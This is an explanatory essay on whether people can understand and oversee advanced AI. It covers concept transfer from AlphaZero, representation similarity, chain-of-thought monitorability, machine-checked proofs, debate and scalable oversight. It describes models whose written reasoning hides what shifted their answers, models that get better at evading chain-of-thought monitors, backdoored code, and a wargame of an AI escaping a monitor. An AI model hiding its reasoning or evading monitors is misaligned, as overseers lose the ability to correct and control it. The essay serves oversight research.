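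Values may be harder to understand than smells. In a comment under *The natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence*, someone who appears to be Wentworth put the chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but was less certain about human values themselves. Any learner can find trees and people in the world, but an idea like justice probably depends partly on instincts that a machine never inherited. An overseer might therefore agree with an AI about everything that would happen and still not understand what the AI counted as a good result.

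### Knowing who will win

People can often predict what a system will achieve without understanding how. Chess ratings make this exact. A player's expected score against an opponent, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

where the lead is how many rating points she is ahead. A program with a lead of 800 points should score about 99%. Anyone can work that out without knowing the rules of chess, but nobody could use it to predict the program's next move. Someone who could reliably predict every move would be able to play as well as the program does.

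People can predict that a chess program will win without knowing which moves it will play, because many different games end in the same way. They need to know only that the program is good at finding winning moves. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes people's trust in chess programs this way, and says that science could follow, with theories that predict experimental results extremely well but that no human understands. People might then need AI to explain the theories as well as to invent them.

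This sort of knowledge is enough for an overseer to decide whether to use a system for a job with a clear score. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and proposes tests that would certify a system's performance whether or not anyone understood it. But a chess fan can be sure of the result only because he knows what the program is trying to do, and an overseer is unsure what a powerful agent is trying to do. Confidence that the agent will achieve its aim is reassuring only if the agent is loyal, and alarming otherwise. Predicting the outcome also doesn't show an overseer when to stop the agent.

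Pierucci and colleagues suggest that people could monitor patterns inside a network before they know what those patterns mean. Suppose one unexplained pattern appears in 90% of the runs in which an agent damages a server, and in 1% of the others. If damage happens once in 10,000 runs, a million runs will include about 100 harmful ones. An alarm triggered by the pattern would catch about 90 of these, but it would also go off in about 10,000 harmless runs, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The alarm would still greatly help people decide which runs to read, but they would need to be able to judge what they read.

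*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that knowing one doesn't understand a system may also be useful. A company that admits it can't follow a system's reasoning has a reason to give it less money, fewer passwords and shorter tasks. The danger is greatest when people wrongly believe they understand.

### Readable by design

Instead of trying to keep up with machines as they are, people could build machines that are easier to understand. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that present systems are hard to understand because of their design. A neural network is a flat mass of similar, densely connected units, with far more parameters than it would need just to represent what it has learned. Nearly everything else engineers build has parts within parts. A mechanic can understand a car's brakes without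 thinking about the radio, and Erden would like AI to have a similar structure, so that people could examine each level separately.

The main objection is that making a network readable makes it perform worse. Erden's own account partly supports this, because it attributes much of the success of neural networks to the surplus parameters. Training can get stuck where no small adjustment helps, and the extra parameters give it more ways out. A network without them might be hard to train, even if it were easy to read.

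People who understand every part of a system may still not understand the whole. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives flocks of birds and markets as examples of things that people may fail to understand by studying the individuals in them. Similarly, a company that ran its warehouses with fifty simple programs could understand each program and still not know why they all ordered umbrellas in the same week.

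A moderate loss of performance might be bearable. Suppose that a readable system needed ten times as much computing power as an opaque one to reach the same ability, and that the cost of reaching a given ability fell to a third every year. Readable systems would then be about two years behind. Competing companies would probably accept that delay only under a shared rule, but elsewhere people might hardly notice it. A bank could let an opaque system flag suspicious payments and require a readable one to decide whose account to freeze.

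## What measurements show about how AI thinking diverges from human thinking

How much people should give up to have readable AI systems depends partly on how differently current systems think from humans. Researchers have taught grandmasters chess ideas from a machine, compared networks with one another and with primates, searched a language model for words it hadn't output, and tested how well a monitor can follow what models write. These tests measure different things, so they don't give a single measure of how far machine thought is from human thought.

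### Chess ideas that grandmasters lacked

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed in 2022 that researchers could still recover many familiar human chess concepts from the activity of its network.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations, and at each position its network holds a long list of numbers, z. The researchers worked in four steps:

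1. They took a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen, and several that it had considered and rejected.
2. They looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the chosen line a higher score than the rejected ones at every move. Among all such lists they took the simplest.
3. They checked that AlphaZero could teach the concept to an earlier version of itself, which then had to find the right moves in new positions.
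4. They checked that the concept was new, by testing whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce v more closely than patterns from human games.

In symbols, the second step is to minimise

Σ |vᵢ| such that v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

where v · z means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up. Keeping the sum of the weights small leaves most of them at zero, so the concept contains little that is irrelevant. (For a concept that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality points the other way.)

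*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports that the teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. The researchers then gave four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. The players solved what they could, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The preprint doesn't show which player got which score.

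| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, one grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the sensible one. This detour tempts the opponent to push the pawn, which weakens the cover around his king and makes a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it. Before the lesson, this grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's four plans for this concept, and afterwards found two out of four.

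These results are encouraging, but the test was so small that a single puzzle changes a player's score by six to eight percentage points. It also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from practice, or from easier puzzles in the second test. The scoring may also have hidden some learning, because only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct. Players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes and then chose another.

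The study suggests that AlphaZero had some concepts that people lack but could learn. It provides much less evidence about concepts that no human could learn, because the researchers discarded any concept that AlphaZero couldn't teach to another version of itself. Many of the discarded candidates may have been of no interest, since they applied to only one position. One grandmaster apparently failed to learn a concept that involved valuing space above pieces, but four puzzles are too few to tell whether more practice would have helped.

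Chess players can learn from examples without naming what they have learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people may need new words in other fields. They want a word for each important machine concept, precise enough to be informative but general enough to reuse. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. People already understood length and variety, so this shows only that people can teach a model a word for something they have in mind. An overseer needs to learn words from the model.

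### Networks that grow alike

If different networks learned the same concepts, people who understood one would find the next easier to understand. Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because the third number in one has nothing to do with the third number in the other, so they compare relationships between items instead. They give both networks the same thousand items, for example as photographs to one and captions to the other, and list each item's ten nearest neighbours, the items that the network represents most similarly to it. If the photograph of a beach and its caption have four neighbours in common, the overlap for that item is 4/10, or 0.4. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

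*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) found that vision models and language models represent data in more similar ways as they get larger, although one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. The paper suggests that all such models are approaching the same statistical picture of reality, an idea named after Plato's ideal forms.

Neighbour overlap is a local measure. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes in the whole arrangement. Researchers make a table for each network of how similar it finds every pair of items, adjust both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, and calculate

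CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where K and L are the two tables. A score of 1 means that the tables match except for their scale. The two measures can disagree. Two maps of a city might show the same shops next door to each other but put the airport at very different distances.

Larger models can also get high similarity scores by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, and two with 60 allow 3,600. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated how much of the similarity was due to chance by shuffling the items, so that a picture of a beach might be paired with a caption about a dog. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their finding that, after correcting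 for chance, the growth in similarity with model size largely disappeared when measured by CKA but remained when measured by neighbour overlap.

That would mean that large models place the same things close together but differ in their overall arrangement. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the correction may have removed the trend in CKA because of how it handles the best match between layers. They conclude that whether models converge on a common overall arrangement remains an open question.

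Models can also represent an input similarly but make different decisions about it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision, and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing, had a CKA (a measure of similarity between internal representations) of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612. A CKA of 0.6 is therefore poor evidence that two models have learned the same thing, since much of the similarity may come from their similar design.

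### Better vision, less like a primate's

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares vision networks with primates, including humans. Networks that recognised objects more accurately used to match primate perception and brain activity more closely too. On three benchmarks, that improvement has levelled off as networks have reached human or superhuman accuracy, and in some cases the match has got worse. Linsley, Feng and Serre suspect that the networks have adopted visual strategies that primates don't use.

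Networks can become more like one another while becoming less like people. For example, several small networks that look for fractures in X-rays might each use a mix of clues, including the outline of the bone, which is what doctors look at. If larger networks all learned that a faint texture predicts fractures better and stopped using the outline, they would agree more with one another and less with the doctors. This is one way Wentworth's hope about natural abstractions could fail people.

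Neither kind of score shows whether people could learn what the machines have learned. A radiologist might learn to see the texture with a morning's practice, or the texture might be spread too thinly across the image for any human eye to pick out. To find out, someone would have to try teaching it, as Schut and colleagues did with chess.

### Words that a model hasn't said

With a language model, researchers can also look for thoughts that it could express but hasn't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. For each token, every layer of the network holds a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to h would alter the model's final state at that token and at every later one, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

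J = average of (change in final state / change in h)

The method multiplies h by J, then applies the step the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every possible token. The result is a ranked list of the words the model is disposed to say, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates the model's general disposition to say a word from the effect of any one text.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. Their method found the words "halfway" and "done" in the model, though neither appeared in the request or the answer. In other tests, the method showed that a model had detected a bug in code it was reading, and it found "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

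Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns they found this way the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still spoke fluently, understood what it read and, according to Anthropic, recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The J-space therefore seems to contain much of a model's deliberate reasoning, although most of what the network represents lies outside it.

The J-space's share is hard to express as a percentage, because there are so many word patterns that combinations of them might be able to describe every possible state of the network. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count a state as part of the J-space only if a small number of words can describe it. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, as they admit, and a higher one would give a larger share.

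The processing outside the J-space isn't necessarily alien. Some of it tracks ordinary things such as parts of speech, and people can't report most of their own processing either, such as how they recognise their mother's face. The neuroscientific theory behind the study holds that the human brain also makes a small part of its activity available for reasoning and speech.

The method has a more serious limit, which is that it translates everything into words already in the model's vocabulary. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. A concept with no name, like those that Pierucci and colleagues imagine, might appear as a misleading jumble of near-synonyms or not appear at all. In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. So the study is evidence about the mildest grade of inaccessibility, where people could follow the reasoning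 if they saw it. It can't show how much of the less accessible reasoning people could learn to follow.

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, reviewed the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the Anthropic researchers, and that the study changed partly in response. Their review probably improved the study, but it doesn't replace having another laboratory repeat the experiments.

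### Why written reasoning is readable for now

An overseer would rather read a model's chain of thought than any of this, since it is mostly in plain language. The model also needs to write it to solve hard problems, because a network takes a fixed number of steps before it produces each token. A network with 60 layers can take at most about 60 steps in a row, so a calculation that needs 500 has to pass through the written text, where people can see it.

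In 2025 about forty researchers from universities, government and rival companies called monitoring chains of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). Chains of thought could become less useful to overseers in several ways.

Models could do more computation between words. A looped network runs the same layers several times before it produces each token, so 60 layers used three times allow 180 steps in a row. Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, reportedly works this way. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

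Training can also change how a model writes out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that readable reasoning could disappear if developers changed the rewards they use in training. For example, if a company rewarded short reasoning to save money, the model would probably write less and might leave out something an overseer needed.

Developers could also let a model pass its internal state from one step to the next instead of reasoning in words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a state of 5,000 16-bit numbers could carry up to 80,000 bits. This would let the model carry far more information between steps, but people trying to follow its reasoning would have only numbers to read.

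### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI scores monitorability by asking a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first one did. In some tests the researchers give the first model a hint and the monitor has to say whether the hint changed its answer. *Monitoring monitorability* defines the score as

share of real cases caught × share of other cases correctly cleared

If the monitor flags 80 of the 100 answers that a hint changed and clears 90 of the 100 that it didn't, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every answer would score zero, because it would clear none of the unchanged ones. One that flagged answers by coin toss would score about 0.25.

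OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because it wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when the two models wrote equally long chains of thought, but not in every test. In one set of medical questions, adding the patient's own opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its written reasoning gave medical grounds that looked independent of that opinion. People also do this when they find good reasons for a view their boss has hinted at.

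The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scores show how much another model could infer, which may be more or less than a person could. A model might understand notes that no human could follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two simpler measures: whether the text is legible and whether it covers the reasoning behind the answer. A model does that grading too, because using one is cheap.

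OpenAI also measured how well models can control what they write while they reason. Researchers gave them ordinary exam questions with an extra instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled with this. Among chains of thought of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the success rates were:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
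|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model that can shape its written reasoning on request in harmless ways, such as using lowercase letters, might also be able to shape it for its own purposes. On an easy trivia question, Astra could write about something unrelated and still answer correctly, so it evidently didn't need its written reasoning to find the answer.

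OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives reasons not to panic. Its findings about models evading a monitor come mostly from tests in which researchers told the models to do this. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules, and OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside ordinary text. So the danger may lie mostly in tasks that a model can do without writing its reasoning down. But the need to write reasoning down offers less protection as models learn to do harder tasks without it.

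In November OpenAI studied what makes models harder to monitor. Models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) can do more without a chain of thought, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but treats them together as a sign that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor. The journalist Клайн adds that in some tests, models with more control over their writing were no better at escaping a monitor.

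Business Today reported a similar warning that month from Brockman, who expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become less effective as models do more of their computation without showing it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI passage saying that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was already better than GPT-6 Astra at escaping this monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects the method to have little value soon where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors which see a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch some sabotage attempts.

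Part of this decline is a choice. Earlier research by OpenAI found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, as Клайн reports. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to reach an answer, so a company that answers millions of questions a day has a reason to prefer the larger one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has urged Pachocki to lead the way to an industry standard, according to Fortune. The researchers who signed the 2025 paper had asked developers to report how monitorable their models were. They included Pachocki, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, and some of the people now criticising Astra.

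### Is there a trend across generations?

OpenAI's figures come closest to tracking change over several generations, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and they mostly suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. But they come from one company, and no single test covers all of those models. They also measure how much of a model's thinking a monitor can detect, rather than how much that thinking differs from human thinking. A model could reason in ordinary human concepts without writing any of it down, or write everything down but use familiar words for ideas that no human shares.

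Linsley and colleagues come closer to measuring how strange AI thinking is, because they track how closely networks match primates as the networks improve, but only in vision. The chess study tested one program with four people. None of this shows whether people understand each generation of AI less well than the last, or whether they could catch up if they tried.

To track how AI thinking diverges from human thinking, researchers would have to repeat the same tests on every generation, with people taking part. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, have started by releasing most of OpenAI's monitorability tests, so outsiders can run them too. The tests would need some tasks that stay the same from year to year and others that get harder, since a newer model may write less on the fixed tasks only because they are easy for it.

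Reading time is the simplest thing to measure. Researchers could record how many hours a competent person needs to check the reasoning behind a fixed set of answers, and how many faults she misses if she has only one hour. If the hours needed rose over time, the volume of reasoning would be becoming a bigger problem, even if every step still made sense.

It would be harder to tell slow learning from impossible learning. Researchers could teach a system's concepts to one group of experts, let a similar group practise without the lessons, and measure how much more the first group improved. A simple model of the share they have learned after t hours is

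c × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ describes how slowly they learn and c is the share they would learn eventually. Imagine one system with a τ of 20 hours and a c of 100%, and another with a τ of 5 hours and a c of 64%. After 20 hours of lessons, people would have learned about 63% in both cases. After 60 hours, they would have learned 95% of the first system's concepts but still only 64% of the second's.

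If τ rose from one generation to the next, people would need longer to catch up, and if c fell, more of the machine's thinking would be beyond their understanding. Researchers would have to try several teachers and methods before concluding that the human brain was the cause, because students also stop improving when the lessons are bad.

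## Whether a weaker judge can check a stronger system

People may not need to learn a machine's concepts if they can check its results without them, and checking a result is often much easier than producing it. A driver who has to visit 20 towns and return to the start has about 60 quadrillion possible routes, so finding a short one is hard. But his employer can check that a route is under 500 miles by adding up 20 distances.

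Some claims are harder to check than others. The driver's employer can check that his route is good enough by adding up the distances, but if he says that no shorter route exists, she has to rule out all the others, which is far harder.

Some work is hard to check. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI for a thirty-year plan of research into dementia. Each experiment looks sensible, but the plan gives almost no money to the one approach that would have led to a cure. The ministry may see no sign of trouble for ten years, and even then it may not recognise the mistake, because most dementia research fails anyway and nobody tried a different plan. If officials judged plans by how convincing they sound, a system trained on their approval would learn to write convincing plans, whether or not the plans were good.

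Mathematics is much kinder to a weak judge, because a computer can check a proof step by step.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, the language for machine-checked proofs that OpenAI also used for the Navier–Stokes problem.

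Every step in a Lean proof has to follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive they are. A mathematician who understands none of the argument can still be almost certain that the conclusion follows, even if the author was far more intelligent than any person.

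A judge who checks a proof also needs to know what its conclusion means. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) separates three questions about a proof: whether its steps are valid, whether the formal statement means what mathematicians were asking, and whether the answer matters. Lean, a program that checks proofs, settles only the first question.

For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone stated it in Lean but accidentally defined "prime" as "odd number", the proof would take one line, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean's kernel would accept the proof, and the file might still be called "Goldbach's conjecture".

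Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people would have to read to rule out such mistakes in ten results that OpenAI had released in August. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to about 56 kilobytes, so the proofs were 379 times as long. But the statements relied on 218 definitions written for these results, instead of the standard ones in Lean's shared library, which many people have already examined. A reader therefore had to check those definitions as well as the theorems. In its own records, OpenAI describes the whole collection as "agent-reviewed".

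One of the ten, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was in dispute within a day. A critic argued that the construction failed a condition in the conjecture. Others found an apparent mistake in the criticism, which seemed to be machine-written, and some people asked language models who was right. Four weeks later the dispute was still going on. By contrast, when OpenAI announced another result in May, five mathematicians who had checked it themselves published a shorter version the same day. Other mathematicians accepted that result within weeks, although it came without the formal certificates that OpenAI supplied in August. Two cases can't prove that human readers made the difference, but the first shows that a valid Lean proof may not end an argument.

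### What machines can check in a translation

Kallel and El Louadi argue, following a point Fetzer made about computer programs in 1988, that checking whether a Lean statement correctly expresses the original question can never be fully automatic. A program could compare the statement only with another formal version of the question, and somebody would then have to check that version.

A person has to have the last word, but machines can still find many of the mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorem statements into Lean by hand, reviewed them, and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. In 11 of the translations, the models found mistakes that people had missed. In 7 other cases, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the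 theorem was false. The researchers checked these findings by hand. Mistranslation is common elsewhere too. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections by early October, or about one for every seven statements.

People who want to learn from a proof usually read the version in ordinary language, which Lean doesn't check at all. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how the two versions can come apart. They took the expression

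x³ − x² − x + 1

which is never negative when x is at least −1. It equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but they wrote a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to put this proof into Lean, it corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the false proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. In one place, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean files needs five and so proves less. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean files contain a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. People can then be confident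 that the theorem is true even though nobody has checked the explanation they are reading. An overseer has the same problem when a model's written reasoning doesn't match the computation behind its answer.

### What reviewers found in the October release

Lean covered less than half of the October results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them. One had a sign error in its central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

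Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the issues in an internal audit, while Infobae in November credited outside experts. If OpenAI is right, its own checks caught the error a day late.

By late November reviewers had examined only part of the collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his specialism and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of 38 of the families, lists 19 as having a Lean proof of the main result, but the review didn't include running those proofs.

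Many of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found part of the reason by comparing the Lean proofs in 96 OpenAI projects with those in Lean's main library. Mathematicians usually state an intermediate result because it saves work later. But intermediate results made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, against 13% of the library's. OpenAI's proofs also achieved only 31% of the possible shortening from proving a repeated piece once and reusing it, against 73% for the library. Some of this difference comes from automated tools, which OpenAI's proofs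 use more. Among proofs that didn't use them, the figures were 55% and 86%.

These results suggest that some of the difficulty comes from bad writing, which people or other models could improve, as the five mathematicians did in May. But somebody still has to read the improved version. Suppose 40 results arrive in one field on the same day, and only five people can judge them, each with 100 hours a year to spare. If each result takes 50 hours to judge, they can judge ten a year and will need four years to finish. Meanwhile, the model can produce another result with about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

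By late October, the shortage of judges was delaying a much bigger claim. OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins modern physics, rests on sound mathematics. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

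Checking a proof also doesn't show how a model found it. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat such claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. An overseer has to investigate separately what a system can do and what it did to reach a result.

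### When refuting a lie costs too much

Most of what people want to check can't be written in Lean. Debate is meant to help with some of it, by having one system expose another's mistakes to a human judge. In the earlier dispute over how many primes there are, the honest debater could count the primes and so always knew which half of the range contained the false figure.

Her job is much harder if she can tell that a conclusion is false but not where the argument for it goes wrong. Suppose the argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is bad. She has to choose which half to challenge, then which half of that, and so on down to a single step. If she guesses each time, she has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the bad step. If she checks every step and each takes a day, she needs almost three years. The other side only has to write something long and plausible, and may not know where the fault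 is either. The theory of debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell, but in a case like this they can be harder to refute.

Prover-estimator debate, a scheme proposed in 2025, is meant to spare the honest side this search. One system makes the argument, and its opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of finding the bad one. If she gives each of the 1,024 steps a probability of 99.9%, and doubts about one step have nothing to do with doubts about another, the chance that all of them are true is

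0.999^1024 ≈ 0.36

She can therefore show the judge that the conclusion is doubtful without knowing which step is false.

However, an honest argument of the same length would also score 36%. An honest system needs an argument that can withstand small doubts about its steps, such as one with several separate lines of support. With three independent lines, each 36% likely to be sound, the chance that at least one is sound is about 74%. A historian can often argue this way about who wrote a letter, using the handwriting, the paper and the contents. A long mathematical proof usually fails if a single step is wrong, though the proof assistant Lean can check many such proofs.

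### Four games between unequal players

Two studies from 2024, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, found that a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger agent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, cite both studies, and went on to test how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something:

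- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model judges them.
- In backdoor code, one model hides a flaw in a program that still passes its ordinary tests, and the overseer has to notice it.
- In a wargame, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays its monitor. A third model decides what happens in each of five rounds.

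From the results, the researchers gave each model an Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. These work like the chess ratings described earlier, so the gap between the two ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, her chance is

1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11

or about 9%. If the gap is 200 points, she wins about 24% of the time. If the two ratings are equal, she wins half the games.

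General ability may help more in some games than in others. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for instance, will always draw, even if one is much cleverer. Engels and colleagues therefore compared the game ratings with a measure of general ability, the Chatbot Arena rating, which reflects how much people like a model's answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

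| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improved, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improved on most sets of questions, debaters hardly changed | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Both sides improved, the opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Overseers improved, opponents hardly changed | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate adds less than two percentage points to the 50% a judge would get right by tossing a coin. Its success rate is far higher than those of the other games, but they aren't directly comparable, because a player who acted at random in those games would almost never win. Success generally falls further as the gap widens, and in debate it levels off at about 50%.

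The backdoor result is less alarming than it looks. Even the strongest opponents won barely more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate apparently depends on extending the trend to stronger opponents than the study tested. Smarter models were also no better at hiding a working flaw; they won more often because more of their flaws worked.

These were simple games, and the models deceived one another because the researchers had told them to. In the debates based on a text, the judge couldn't see that text. Quotes from a debater can help a judge who is only missing the text, but they may not help one who can't follow the argument. The study used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are much weaker than the systems of late 2026. Since both overseers and opponents have improved, the percentages could now be higher or lower.

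### When smaller steps make things worse

The estimates in the table allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model helps to inspect the next. Every inspection has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. Engels and colleagues worked out how many steps would give the whole chain the best chance of success.

Suppose general ability adds equally to both sides' ratings in the game, and an overseer and an opponent of equal ability are evenly matched. An overseer then has a 9% chance of succeeding in a single inspection of an opponent 400 points stronger. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step has a 24% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is about 6%. With four steps of 100 points, the chance that all succeed falls below 2%.

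Now suppose the game favours the overseer, so that she is effectively 400 points ahead of an opponent of equal ability. A single inspection of the stronger opponent then has a 50% chance of success. With two steps, she has a 76% chance at each and a 58% chance of succeeding at both. With four steps, the overall chance falls to 52%.

In this simple model, a chain of overseers therefore helps only when catching a cheat is easier than cheating for players of equal ability. Developers might gain more by giving AI systems work that is easy to check than by adding another overseer. For example, they could ask for a program together with a proof that it meets its specification.

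### Marking without the answers

The researchers could score these games because they knew which answers were true and which programs had flaws. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments also needed known answers to measure how much of the gap the student closed.

An overseer of a superhuman system has only her own judgement to mark it by. Take the earlier example of a supervisor who is right 60% of the time and trains a student who is right 75% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, if their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right and when both are wrong:

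0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55

So the better student agrees with her only 55% of the time. A student who copied all her mistakes would always agree with her but be right only 60% of the time. If she chose the student who agreed with her more often, she would choose the worse one.

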